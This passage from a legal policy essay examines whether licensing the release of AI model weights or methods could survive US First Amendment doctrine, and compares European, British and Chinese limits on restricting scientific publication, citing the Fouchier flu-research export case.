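Earlier cases suggest what those protections might be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required three safeguards for a licensing system that restricts speech. The official must decide within a short, fixed period, the applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge, and the government must go to court and prove its case to stop publication. Under other cases, officials must also follow clear standards, so that they can't refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker.

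A licence for weights could meet these conditions. Congress might require testing only for models above a stated level of ability, give officials 30 days to act, and make them show a judge evidence that a model would greatly help someone build a biological weapon. If courts treated the rule as "content-neutral", meaning it didn't depend on the ideas a model expressed, the government would only have to show that the rule served an important interest and didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. If they applied strict scrutiny, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

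Officials could meet deadlines of this kind for the small number of very capable open models released each year, but they would struggle to do so for thousands of papers. Each refusal could also be challenged in court, where a judge would need to understand the method. The safeguards would make the licence less useful against unfamiliar dangers, since officials would have to allow a model's release if they couldn't prove the risk in time.

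### Outside the United States

Most other democracies protect speech but allow more restrictions before publication than the United States does. The European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on expression that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society, including for national security. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints very carefully but doesn't presume them unlawful to the same degree as American courts do.

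The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his flu manuscript to *Science*, under EU rules on technology with both civilian and military uses. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that neither exemption applied. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence. A European government could try the same approach with an AI method, but it would first have to add the method to the list of controlled technology.

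In Britain, the Export Control Act 2002 bars ministers from using export controls to stop researchers from publishing or communicating in the ordinary course of their work, unless the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Chinese courts offer no comparable check on the state, so the main limits on its power to restrict publication are practical and commercial.

A national rule also has limited reach. GRPO came from a Chinese company and the Apertus recipe from Swiss universities, so an American ban on publishing methods would have stopped neither. A ban by the United States alone would restrict its own researchers while those abroad continued to publish.
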